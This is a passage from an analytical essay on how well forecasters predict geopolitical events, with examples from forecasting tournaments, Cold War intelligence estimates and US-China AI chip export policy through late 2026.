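The last step makes sense if people have different evidence. Suppose three forecasters each say 70%, for different reasons. Each would probably become more confident after hearing the other two, so the group's forecast should be above 70%. One way to raise it is to square the odds, which turns 70% into about 84%. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) report in *Forecasting Tournaments* that the complete method beat the simple average of the crowd.

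In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) analysed 888,328 of the project's forecasts, made by 1,832 people on 380 questions. Untrained people working alone had a mean Brier score of 0.189, and trained groups had a score 28% lower, at 0.136. Because the project assigned training and teams at random, this is good evidence that training and teamwork together improve accuracy.

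Superforecasters did better still, at 0.093, but the project had picked them for doing well, so part of their lead could have been luck. Lucky forecasters should fall back towards the average the next year, but *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (2015) found that these forecasters stayed accurate two years in a row.

Friedman and colleagues also tested whether exact percentages are worth giving. They replaced each forecast with the middle of one of three equal ranges, as if the forecaster had said only "low", "medium" or "high". Brier scores, where lower is better, became 12% worse on average, and the superforecasters' scores more than tripled. For example, a forecaster who gives an event a 3% chance scores 0.0009 if it doesn't happen. Replaced with "low", the same forecast counts as about 17% and scores 0.028. An analyst who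 says only that a Chinese takeover of DeepSeek is "unlikely" loses information in the same way.

These results are mostly about the near future. On average, people made their forecasts 76 days before the question closed. Open Philanthropy describes an unpublished analysis of how accuracy changed with the time left before closing, based roughly on how often forecasters were on the right side of 50%. About 375 days before a question closed, ordinary forecasters did no better than chance. Superforecasters did much better than chance, and about as well as they did at 125 days. So some people can probably predict world events a year ahead, but the project provides no evidence about a question such as who will lead in AI in 2030.

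### Forecasts from 1988 and 1997, scored in 2022

To study longer horizons, Tetlock went back to forecasts he had collected as a sideline to *Expert Political Judgment*. In 1988, he asked 13 people how likely each of 21 candidates was to declare itself a nuclear power and test a bomb within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, he asked 34 people about a similar list and about the likelihood of 40 border changes and secessions.

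Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, scored the answers once the 25 years had passed:

| | Nuclear proliferation | Border changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brier score, experts | 0.034 | 0.097 |
| Brier score, non-experts | 0.057 | 0.092 |
| Brier score for always giving the average rate | About 0.08 | About 0.13 |
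| Rise in Brier score for each extra year | 0.002 | 0.005 |

Experts clearly beat non-experts at forecasting nuclear weapons but were no better on borders, where error grew 2.5 times as fast. On both topics, both groups still beat a constant forecast of the average rate, which nobody could have known in advance.

The nuclear experts' advantage came mainly from distinguishing countries that would pursue nuclear weapons successfully from those that wouldn't. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a follow-up article by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, gives the average 25-year forecasts. Experts gave Pakistan, North Korea and India chances of 71% to 75%, while non-experts gave them 51% to 54%. All three went on to test weapons. Experts also gave lower chances than non-experts to Taiwan (1% against 7%) and Iraq (37% against 49%). When experts gave a chance above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the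 time, compared with 45% for non-experts, so they weren't just predicting proliferation more often.

The experts' biggest mistake was their forecast for Iran. They gave it a 52% chance of becoming a nuclear power, but it had not declared a bomb by 2022. Tetlock and colleagues consider this a close call and checked how the experts' advantage would have changed if Iran had become a nuclear power. The advantage would have grown slightly, and if Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya had also got the bomb, it would have shrunk but not disappeared.

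The follow-up article adopts the political scientist Daniel Treisman's explanation for the difference between the two topics. A country needs certain materials, skills and motives to build a bomb, and specialists know what they are. Borders change for many unrelated reasons, and someone who understands Sri Lanka's separatists may know little about Quebec's.

If that is right, experts should have a larger advantage in forecasting how many AI chips China can make than in forecasting whether Beijing will nationalise its laboratories. Chipmaking requires known machines and materials, although specialists can still get it wrong, as Jeffrey Kessler apparently did when he underestimated Huawei's output. Nationalisation, like a border change, could happen in many unrelated ways.

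The evidence is thin, however. Only four of the 13 forecasters in 1988 were proliferation experts. Of the 34 in 1997, only 11 were proliferation experts and nine were experts on borders. The experts' advantage also depends heavily on India, Pakistan and North Korea, the only three countries that joined the declared nuclear powers.

By the follow-up's own coding, Pakistan in 1998 was the only case of proliferation within five years of a forecast. A decision-maker who acted whenever an expert's five-year forecast reached 30% would have caught 82% of cases, with only 4% false alarms, but the 82% almost certainly means that nine of the 11 experts gave Pakistan at least 30%.

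The forecasters also worked fast, at about one country a minute, and could only answer in steps of 10 percentage points. Tetlock and colleagues told them to round anything below 5% down to zero, and 65% of all answers were zero. The researchers chose slow-changing topics to give forecasters a fair chance, and they attribute any success to easy questions in a calm period. AI has changed much faster than the number of nuclear powers ever did.

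Under one proposal, sceptics and optimists about long-range forecasting would settle their argument by each stating, before a new study, how likely they think a given result is. For example, sceptics might give a 10% chance that experts will have a clear advantage in forecasts beyond 25 years, and optimists 50%. If the study then found such an advantage, someone who had thought the two sides equally likely to be right should now think there is an 83% chance that the optimists are right.

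Few older forecasts are good enough to score. Open Philanthropy searched for sets of forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead and found that most gave no probabilities, had no baseline for comparison or were too vague. One forecast from 1964 was that by 2000 automation would have progressed to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". Nobody defined what would count as such a machine, so it is impossible to tell whether the forecast came true. Some current forecasts about AGI will be impossible to judge in 2060 for the same reason.

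### How small risks add up

A forecaster who gets the next five years right can still get the next 25 wrong by adding up the risk badly. If an event has the same probability f in every period, and the periods don't affect each other, the chance that it happens at least once in T periods is:

1 − (1 − f)^T

In the formula, the chance that the event happens at least once is 1 minus the chance that it never happens. Tetlock and colleagues use the example of a 1% risk of nuclear war each year. The chance of avoiding war is 0.99 for one year and 0.99^100, or 36.6%, for a century. The chance of at least one war in the century is therefore 63.4%. Adding the yearly risks would give 100%, and averaging them would give 1%.

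In 1997, the proliferation experts gave a 5% chance that someone would use nuclear weapons in combat within 10 years and a 40% chance within 100 years. These answers are almost perfectly consistent, because a 5% chance every decade compounds to about 40% over a century. Non-experts said 13% and 42%, but a 13% chance every decade compounds to about 75%. These are group averages, so the check is only approximate, but the non-experts seem to have kept their 100-year estimate too close to their 10-year estimate.

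The yearly risk of a political event caused by AI probably won't be constant. Suppose the chance that a government seizes a laboratory is 1% this year and doubles every year as AI becomes more important. The forecaster then has to multiply the different chances of avoiding it:

1 − (0.99 × 0.98 × 0.96 × 0.92 × 0.84) = 28% over five years

A constant 1% would give only 4.9%. Two analysts could agree completely about this year and still differ almost sixfold about the next five.

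The scores are also a weak test of forecasts about rare disasters. Nobody used nuclear weapons in the 25 years after 1997, so the experts, who had been less worried, did better than the non-experts. If a nuclear war had broken out by 2007, the experts would have done worse, with a Brier score of 0.85 against 0.73. We can't tell whether the risk in those years was tiny or the world was lucky. If nobody has carried out a preventive attack on an AI project by 2030, the same doubt will apply to people who said one was very unlikely.

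The Brier score also barely separates bad forecasts of a disaster from terrible ones. If war breaks out, a forecast of 1% scores 0.980 and a forecast of 0.1% scores 0.998. Tetlock and colleagues recommend a logarithmic score for such events, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. The two forecasts would then score 4.6 and 6.9. The 0.1% forecast would get a much larger penalty, which is reasonable if a government had relied on the forecast.

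### Foretell's three worlds for 2025

Few AI forecasters can wait 25 years for a score. Foretell, a crowd forecasting project at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, tried to get earlier evidence by connecting long-range scenarios to short questions. Aiken and Page (2020), in *Three Possible 2025 Worlds that Should Inform Policy Today*, imagined 2025 in three versions:

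| World | American-Chinese tensions | AI industry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Domestic & Securitized" | High | Weak |
| "Virtually Integrated" | Low | Strong |
| "Tense Economic-Security Balance" | High | Strong |

For each one, they worked backwards to identify signs that should appear within 3 to 18 months. Rising tension, for example, should show up in trade levels, bans on particular companies, visas for Chinese workers and territorial conflicts. Job advertisements for machine learning and the revenue of big technology firms would measure the strength of the industry. Foretell's users could then forecast each of these numbers.

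A hypothetical example shows how the short questions help. Suppose the three worlds start out equally likely. Technology revenue then rises, which had an 80% chance in the two worlds with a strong industry and a 30% chance in the other. Washington also bans another Chinese company, which had a 70% chance in the two tense worlds and a 30% chance in the friendly one. If the two events are independent within each world, the chance of the third world, which is tense and has a strong industry, rises from 33% to 55%, while the first falls to 21% and the second to 24%.

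The third world came closest to what happened. In April 2025, the United States and China raised tariffs on each other's goods above 100%, and American investment in AI boomed that year. Limits on selling chips to China set national security against the interests of companies such as Nvidia, the kind of conflict Aiken and Page described.

The scenario was less accurate about the details. It attributed the boom to the pandemic, which would increase public interest in health screening, driverless cars and robots, but language models did much more to cause it. It also predicted that the balance between security and privacy would reshape party politics in the United States, but there was little sign of that in 2025. It predicted growing tension between technology firms and the Pentagon, but in 2025 the Pentagon was signing AI contracts with the leading laboratories. The Pentagon's open dispute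 with Anthropic came a year later.

The match is only weak evidence of skill. The three worlds cover three of the four combinations of tension and industry strength, leaving out only low tension with a weak AI industry, so one of them was likely to fit. Aiken and Page also gave no probabilities, so the scenarios have no Brier score, although forecasts of the short questions could be scored.

The short questions also had limits. The last of the 18-month windows closed in December 2021, before the United States imposed broad chip controls in October 2022 and OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, so forecasters could have answered every question correctly without anticipating either event. Some signs were also ambiguous. A trade truce was supposed to indicate falling tension, but the truces of 2025 followed a tariff war and left most of the dispute in place. A project like this therefore needs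 to add questions every year and check whether the old signs still mean what its designers thought.

### The State of AI Report's scorecard

The annual State of AI Report makes about ten predictions for the next 12 months, then grades them itself a year later. The predictions don't come with probabilities, but they are one of the few public records of AI predictions that includes politics. State of AI Report (2026) brings the total graded to 69, of which 33 were hits, 13 were partly right and 23 were misses. If each partly right prediction counts as half a hit, the success rate is 57%.

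In July 2026, the report scored its predictions from 2018 to 2024 by subject, getting 75% on industry and 38% on geopolitics. This fits the idea that companies are easier to predict than governments, but only ten predictions were about industry and four about geopolitics. The four were one hit, one partial success and two misses. If the true hit rate were 53% for every subject, not counting partial successes, the report would still get at most one hit in four predictions about 27% of the time by chance.

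The gap between geopolitics and industry has already narrowed. The full list in State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) adds three geopolitical predictions from 2025, which were a hit, a partial success and a miss. These raise the figure for geopolitics to 43%, while one new miss lowers the figure for industry to 68%.

The result also depends on how the predictions are categorized. A 2018 prediction that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the American-Chinese trade war counts as hardware and was a miss. Moving it to geopolitics would have lowered the July figure from 38% to 30%. A 2023 prediction that global AI governance would make little progress beyond voluntary commitments counts as policy and was a hit. Moving it as well would have raised the figure to 42%.

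The grades are open to dispute. The report counted its loosely worded prediction about a Chinese laboratory and a major leaderboard as a hit because Moonshot's Kimi K3 came first in Arena's web development ranking in July 2026, though it notes that the model led on one task, not overall. It also gave half a point, before the November vote, to a prediction that opposition to data centres would sway the 2026 American elections.

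The report's predictions most often miss because the timing is wrong. Its prediction about chips and the trade war was due in 2019 and was graded a miss, but three years later chips were at the centre of American export controls. The warning would have been useful to a company that started looking for other suppliers in 2018, while a trader who bet on the event happening within a year would have lost money.

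The formula for cumulative risk is a fairer way to judge such cases. Suppose a forecaster in 2018 had given the chip conflict a 20% chance each year. That implies a 59% chance within four years, so a quiet first year followed by a conflict in 2022 would be unsurprising. The forecaster would lose only 0.04 points on the first year's question. But someone who had been certain of a conflict in the first year would score 1, the worst possible, and the conflict in 2022 shouldn't change that score.

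To get credit for being early, the report would have to publish two probabilities in advance, such as a 20% chance that an event happens within one year and a 60% chance within four. Its 2023 prediction that someone would spend over $1 billion training a single model was also early, and would have benefited from two such probabilities.

Some misses had other causes. According to the report, its forecasts sometimes identified the right trend but the wrong company, as Intelligence Rising did when its designers left out startups. The forecasts also sometimes got the direction wrong. One from 2024 predicted that investment in humanoid robots would trail off, but it rose from $1.4 billion to $3 billion.

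None of the report's nine open predictions for 2027 is filed under geopolitics. The closest is that an AI-led cyberattack will steal the complete weights of a closed frontier model from a leading laboratory, but the prediction doesn't specify who would be responsible. Another reads only "AGI 2027", with no definition or test, although the report describes all its predictions as checkable.

### Platforms, panels and AI forecasters

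Forecasting platforms collect many more questions than an annual report can. The Metaculus forecast about a Chinese frontier laboratory scores 0.029, but the platform's overall score on yes-or-no questions about AI is 0.207. That looks worse than the 0.153 that Friedman and colleagues found for all Good Judgment forecasters, but the two groups answered different questions, and AI may be harder to predict than elections. Only a test in which both groups answered the same questions could show which was better.

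Platforms and expert panels often ask for a date as well as a probability. Tetlock and colleagues recommend asking first whether an event will ever happen, and then, if it does, by what dates it will be 25%, 50% and 75% likely to have happened. Unlike the scale of tenths, this method lets people express very small risks. But readers can easily misunderstand the answers. If a panel gives a 40% chance that Washington and Beijing will ever sign a binding limit on AI training, and a median date of 2035 assuming they do, it is giving only a 20% chance of a treaty by 2035, so the headline "experts expect a treaty by 2035" would be false.

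In Tetlock's early research, formal statistical models beat the foxes, the hedgehogs and the more-of-the-same rule. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that people tend to expect too much change in the short term and too little in the long term, and that a simple program can correct for this.

Even the nuclear experts' success may not have required complicated reasoning. Tetlock and colleagues think that a few questions could reproduce most of their forecasts:

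- Does the country have an active weapons programme?
- Does it believe that its existence is under threat?
- Could alliances or treaties reassure it?
- Could sanctions, military strikes or economic help persuade it to stop?

An analyst could write a similar list for the nationalisation of AI laboratories, asking for instance whether the state depends on a laboratory and whether milder controls would work. But a statistical model also needs past cases to estimate how much each answer matters, and while there are several decades of cases for nuclear weapons, there are almost none for frontier AI laboratories.

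Language models can process far more news than a person and answer thousands of questions a day, but they don't solve the shortage of outcomes. To test a model fairly on past events, researchers must use events missing from its training data and stop it from finding later articles that reveal the answer. A model whose training data end in June 2026 can therefore have a record of at most six months by December. That is long enough to score forecasts of a new chip rule or a planned summit, but not a forecast of whether China will nationalise DeepSeek by the end of 2027.

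Researchers could test an older model over a longer period. A model trained on data up to 2021 could make five-year forecasts that can now be checked, including whether the United States would restrict chip sales to China and how China would respond. But it would be much weaker than the models of 2026, so a poor result would be little evidence of how well they forecast. A good result would be more informative, provided the researchers chose the questions without favouring events they already knew had happened.

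## How secrecy, policy reversals and the forecasts themselves cause errors

Even forecasters with good records depend on what they can observe, and governments hide much of what matters most. Governments also change their policies faster than their interests, and sometimes react to the forecasts. American estimates of Soviet weapons are a good case for studying the effects of secrecy, because the documents are now public and historians know what the Soviet Union had.

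### The first Soviet atomic bomb

In October 1946, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union would produce its first atomic bomb between 1950 and 1953. In July 1948, CIA director Roscoe Hillenkoetter wrote to President Truman that a Soviet bomb was "remotely possible" by mid-1950, but that the most probable date was mid-1953. The agencies kept both dates in their July 1949 estimate.

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, ten months before the earliest date American analysts had thought possible and almost four years before the date they had thought most probable. An American aircraft collected radioactive debris over the North Pacific on 3 September. A CIA memorandum of 20 September still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date, apparently because the analysts who wrote it had not heard about the debris. If so, secrecy inside the American government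 made the error last longer.

The analysts had hardly any sources inside the Soviet programme. They based their estimates partly on how long the Western programme had taken and how much uranium ore the Soviets could get. The analysts did not know that Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked on the American bomb, had given its design to Soviet intelligence. Soviet scientists copied the design for their first test. They also had uranium that Soviet troops had seized in Germany, and they had started a plutonium reactor in the Urals in June 1948.

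Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw American wartime science, relied much less on intelligence and did better. In September 1944, they warned that any country with good scientists and engineers could catch up in three or four years. The Soviet Union took just over four years from the first American test. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, thought the Soviets might need 20. Bush and Conant's main assumption, that the basic physics was no secret, turned out to matter more than estimates of ore.

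### The missile gap

A few years later, American analysts made the opposite mistake. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957, they tried to predict how many intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) it would have ready to fire at the United States.

| Date of estimate | Period it covered | Soviet ICBMs or launchers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| August 1958 | 1960 | 100 |
| August 1958 | 1961 or 1962 | 500 |
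| August 1960 | Mid-1961 | 50 (Army and Navy), 150 (CIA) or 200 (Air Force) |
| June 1961 | Mid-1961 | 50–100 |
| September 1961 | September 1961 | 10–25 |
| Known today | September 1961 | Four launch pads at the only operational base, plus a few at a test site |

The 1958 figures described what Soviet industry could build if its leaders gave missiles top priority, but many readers took them as a forecast of what it would build. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged this reading by boasting about mass-producing missiles. But the first Soviet ICBM was huge and slow to fuel, so his government built very few and waited for a better one. It put more effort into shorter-range missiles that could hit Europe.

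American U-2 spy planes photographed parts of the Soviet Union from 1956 until the Soviets shot one down in May 1960. The photographs showed no large missile force, but they missed most of the country, so the Air Force could argue that the missiles were somewhere else. Finding nothing should still have made analysts much more confident that the force was small. Suppose the photographs covered 15% of the places where a missile site could be. The chance of missing every site would be about 4% (0.85²⁰) if there were 20 sites in unrelated places, and 52% if there were four. Clouds and camouflage would weaken the inference. Satellites settled the question in 1960 and 1961 by photographing much more of the country.

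In the first case, analysts missed a stolen design. In the second, they knew roughly what the factories could produce but not what the leaders wanted. These errors had different causes, so they don't support a simple correction such as always assuming that the rival is further ahead than it looks.

### What AI developers can hide

A new AI training method can be as valuable as the bomb design and as easy to steal, and a laboratory can use its best model internally for months before outsiders learn of it. Leaders' intentions about AI are as hidden as Khrushchev's were.

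Outsiders can see other parts of AI development much better than they could Soviet weapons. Satellites photograph data centres, and anyone can test an open-weight model. Researchers may also be able to tell what hardware a developer used. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a study that found numerical patterns in the published weights of leading Chinese models. The patterns suggest that the developers trained the models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the US government bars from China.

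Chip supplies are partly visible. Authorities have spent more than two years investigating whether Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, diverted Nvidia chips to China, according to Head Topics' *Nvidia Reinstates Huang as CEO*. Legal sales leave better records, but even those are easy to misread:

- Washington approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced AI chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, by licensing data that a House committee released in November.
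- About 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China, as Reuters reported and Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) repeated.
- Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October.

At an assumed $25,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy 96,000 chips, while the 600,000 in Hong Kong would be worth $15 billion. Nvidia had sold very little to China under licence before that quarter, so either it had not yet counted most of the chips in Hong Kong as sales, or one of the reports is wrong. An analyst who treated all 900,000 approvals as working chips would raise a Chinese total of about 2 million H100-equivalents by as much as 45%. Readers made the same mistake in 1958, when they confused what the Soviet Union could have with what it would have.

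### Twenty months of decisions on chips

Those chips were in Hong Kong because both governments kept changing their policies. Nvidia had weakened its H20 chip so that it could legally sell it to China. In April 2025, Washington told Nvidia that it now needed a licence for the H20, and the company wrote off about $4.5 billion. In May, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration had issued in January.

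The restriction on H20 sales lasted about four months. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that American companies should keep the Chinese market, and in August Washington allowed some sales in return for 15% of the revenue. But Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security flaws in the H20 and discouraged companies from buying it.

At the end of September 2025, the United States extended its trade blacklists to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms. China then announced sweeping controls on rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics, and the two presidents agreed to a truce. The United States suspended the rule for a year from 10 November, about six weeks after issuing it (Federal Register, 2025).

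In December, Trump went further and said Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office, put this into effect in January 2026. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review of licence applications. Shipments of a chip to China and Macau could not exceed half of what its maker sold for use in the United States, and buyers had to prevent unauthorised customers from using the chips remotely. The American government would take 25%.

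Beijing hesitated again, and officials told some companies that they would approve purchases only in special circumstances, such as university research, according to a report cited in Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026). By March, Chinese authorities had reportedly approved imports, but many of the chips still did not arrive. PC Gamer's *China reportedly approves imports of Nvidia's H200 GPU* (2026) suggests that Beijing was balancing its AI developers' need for good hardware against its own chipmakers' need for customers.

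### The November 2026 rule

In November 2026, Huang resigned after reports of extramarital affairs, including one with a former Megaspeed executive whom American officials suspected of links to Chinese intelligence. Beijing denied having tried to spy on him. On 16 November, BIS released a rule on rented computing, a gap that Chinese companies had used for years. Its main provisions, set out in BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) and explained in National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), work like this:

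1. Each chip has a "total processing performance", its speed multiplied by the number of bits in each operation.
2. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that gives companies with headquarters in China, or in certain other countries, access to more than 12 million units of this measure.
3. Linked data centres that share work count together, so an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting a cluster.
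4. Suppliers also need licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, with an exception for American companies that meet reporting requirements.

The limit equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Voice of America's Ukrainian-language report *США обмежили віддалений доступ Росії та Китаю до передових чипів для суперінтелекту* gives about 330 advanced Nvidia chips. The two figures agree if the second refers to newer chips with slightly more than twice the performance. Both are small compared with the number of chips in the clusters that train frontier models.

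The next eight days brought more reversals. On 17 November, Nvidia announced, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping licensed chips to China, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. On 23 November, Nvidia's board reinstated Huang at Trump's urging, days after refusing to. Trump said that the attorney general had found no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang (Orton, 2026, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*). On 24 November, Beijing extended its own pause on restricting exports of gallium and other minerals to the United States, though it could easily have retaliated by letting the pause expire.

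### Where stable interests fail as a guide

An analyst who assumed that each country acts on stable national interests could have made these reasonable forecasts:

| Date | Forecast | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April 2025 | Washington has restricted the H20, so it will not sell China anything stronger. | Trump approved the H200 eight months later. |
| January 2026 | China lacks good chips, so Beijing will let its companies buy every H200 they can. | Beijing held up many purchases. |
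| October 2026 | Washington wants better relations, so it will not add major chip controls just before a summit. | BIS released the new rule three days before the leaders met. |
| 17 November 2026 | China will soon carry out its threat of countermeasures. | A week later, Beijing extended its pause on mineral controls. |

Policy is hard to forecast partly because the same interest can justify opposite policies. American officials who want to stay ahead of China can refuse to sell it chips, or they can sell it older ones to keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology, which was Huang's argument. The outcome depends on which group the president listens to. Suppose the group that favours controls would issue a given rule 90% of the time and the group that favours sales would issue it 20% of the time. If the second group has an 80% chance of deciding the matter, the probability of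 the rule is 34%. If a scandal cuts that chance to 40% without changing either group's views, the probability rises to 62%.

The November rule is consistent with this. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release, an odd announcement for an export control office to make about its own rule. Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, attributed the rule to the scandal. GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* makes the same argument and adds that the administration designed the rule to calm public anger without provoking Beijing too much.

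The scandal probably explains the timing better than the content. The House of Representatives had already passed a bill on remote access in January, so anyone following Congress knew that the loophole was a target. The forecast that Washington would keep the H200 from China was wrong, but the broader forecast that it would keep the best chips from China held up throughout. Washington never let Nvidia sell China its Blackwell or Rubin chips, the two newest generations. Trump did suggest that China might get Blackwell chips in two or three years, as CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports, but only once they were no longer the most advanced.

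Beijing's restraint has a similar explanation. The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* argues that the 2027 party leadership congress gives Xi a reason to keep relations stable. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the commerce ministry, told the newspaper that China was being patient while Washington decided what it wanted, but could still act later. The fourth forecast in the table may therefore have been early rather than wrong.

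Forecasters can at least allow for how often policy changes. The American decisions described here include seven major changes in 20 months. If changes came at random at that rate, the chance of a year without one would be under 2%. That figure is rough because the changes were unevenly spaced, with none between mid-January and mid-November 2026. Even so, a forecast of China's compute for 2027 should probably cover several possible sets of rules. The Institute for Progress had expected overseas rentals to supply nearly a third of that compute, so enforcing this one rule could change the total a great deal.

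### Japan's Fifth Generation and the American response

Analysts outside government face another problem when officials take their forecasts seriously. In 1982, Japan's trade ministry began a ten-year project to build "fifth generation" computers that would run many processors at once, reason with logical rules and understand ordinary language. In their 1983 book *The Fifth Generation*, the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned that Japan could take the lead in computing and that the United States needed a national response.

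In October 1983, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, published a plan called Strategic Computing and sought about $600 million for its first five years. DARPA promised a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help manage naval battles. Fear of Japan helped persuade Congress to fund the plan, but Robert Kahn, a DARPA manager, already wanted a large computing programme, and the military applications appealed to politicians in their own right. Britain and the European Community also started computing programmes partly in response to Japan.

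Neither big project achieved its main goal. By 1992, the Japanese had built working machines with hundreds of processors and a programming language for them, but few people wanted either. Ordinary computers had improved so quickly that special hardware for logical reasoning offered little advantage. DARPA's vehicle could follow some roads slowly but had trouble with shadows and changing light. The agency cut back the AI work in the late 1980s and moved towards high-performance computing, where its spending had more lasting effects.

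The evidence suggests that the American response did not prevent a Japanese victory. The Japanese project failed because it had chosen the wrong kind of machine, and it would probably have failed even if DARPA had spent nothing. A forecaster can claim that a warning worked only if the response to it could have affected whatever kept the danger from arriving.

### How AI companies promoted a race with China

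The present race has a better-documented lobbying history. In Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, one of the co-authors of a forthcoming paper on the subject traces American fears of losing to China's 2017 AI plan, and then shows how companies used them:

- In 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of public dollars to keep up, as the New Yorker reported. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.
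- In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting work on technologies such as facial recognition could leave American companies behind Chinese ones.
- Alexandr Wang of Scale AI warned Congress that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. His company won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022.
- In 2024, opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models, ran a website warning that it would "let China take the lead on AI". The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for it.
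- OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its 2025 comments on the government's AI Action Plan and used it to support every policy it proposed.

This is strong evidence that companies used the race to ask for things they wanted anyway, but weaker evidence that they caused the policies, since officials had their own reasons to worry about China. Companies also cite the race in support of opposing policies, with Anthropic arguing for tighter chip controls and Nvidia for looser ones. A forecaster who hears a company say that America must beat China therefore learns little about the policy that will follow.

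Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, examines the argument that the race is a reason to oppose safety rules. For the argument to work, he writes, a lead gained by moving faster has to last, rules have to slow developers down significantly, and the extra speed has to improve security more than the lack of rules harms it. He disputes the first assumption with figures showing that the test-score gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. Test-score percentages are a poor measure of whether a lead lasts, and the gap in time has stayed at roughly seven months. But his conclusion may still hold on the better measure, since a lead of months is short compared with the years it takes to build a safety agency.

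Race rhetoric could also be self-fulfilling. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was in Shanghai in 2025 when the US government published its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance. One Chinese participant told her that this declaration made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. If many officials reacted the same way, American talk of a race would help to create one.

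The rest of Transformer's evidence, however, suggests that the prophecy has not fulfilled itself so far, because Beijing has not joined a race to AGI after nine years of American talk about one. The article finds no reference to AGI or superintelligence in China's main AI strategy, only a cautious mention of general AI in the country's latest five-year plan, and no move to pool its compute. The prophecy has had more effect in the United States, where fear of China helped to produce the chip controls of 2022. Those controls then gave Beijing a stronger reason to build its own chip industry.

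### Whether any lead will feel large enough

Dario Amodei writes in his essay on pacing AI development that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because projects linked to the Communist Party would otherwise pull ahead. Qian examines this condition closely. People in Washington told her that a larger lead would make them more comfortable with slowing down, but when she asked how large, nobody had a clear answer.

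Qian predicts that no measured lead over China will be enough to reassure Americans. Tests have consistently shown Chinese models to be months behind, yet Americans keep describing China as catching up or about to win. When the tests look reassuring, people point instead to China's electricity, talent, data or use of AI in factories. She thinks they often mistake a plan for an achievement, a resource for a useful capability, or a single example for the whole country. For each supposed advantage, she asks whether it would let China overtake the United States during a slowdown lasting months, which is a much narrower question than whether it helps China at all.

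A small formula shows what she is worried about. If the lead is L months and leaders insist on keeping a margin of M months, they can slow down by:

allowed slowdown = L − M

If the United States has a lead of seven months and requires a margin of five, it could slow down by two months. Suppose export controls then raise the lead to 13 months. If the required margin stays at five, the United States could slow down by eight months. But if its leaders come to see the larger lead as their only protection and raise the margin to 13, it can't slow down at all. Qian forecasts that the required margin will keep rising with the lead. Supporters of pacing could show that she is wrong by stating the required margin in advance, along with the test they will use to measure the lead.

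Some evidence already counts against the strongest version of her claim. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August 2026, when the American lead was about six months. But safety problems had forced the pause, and two weeks is much easier to accept than a slower pace for the whole industry. Her argument looks stronger in Washington. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the November rule because it would help protect America's lead, according to the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). He did not suggest using any of that lead to slow down.

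### The case that the warnings are right

The rivalry is real. China's government aims to lead the world in AI by 2030, and Chinese companies use distillation and smuggled chips to keep up. Martin Lau, president of the Chinese technology company Tencent, said that the November rule "sets everyone back in China", so the controls affect a competitor that was making real use of American hardware. Transformer accepts that some people who warn about China have legitimate concerns, and Abiri accepts that AI creates national security problems. They mainly object to the idea of a single finish line and to the policies that people justify with it.

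Arithmetic also partly justifies Amodei's condition, even if his company stands to gain from it. If the United States had a seven-month lead and stopped for a year while China continued, China would probably end up ahead.

A warning was not necessarily wrong if people acted on it and the harm never came. In the late 1990s, programmers warned that many computers would fail in January 2000 because they stored years as two digits. Governments and companies spent huge sums on repairs, and little went wrong. Some people concluded that the warning had been foolish, although the repairs had fixed many real faults. Nobody could tell from the countries that made the most repairs whether the most alarming forecasts had been right, but countries that spent much less also had few serious failures, so those forecasts were probably exaggerated.

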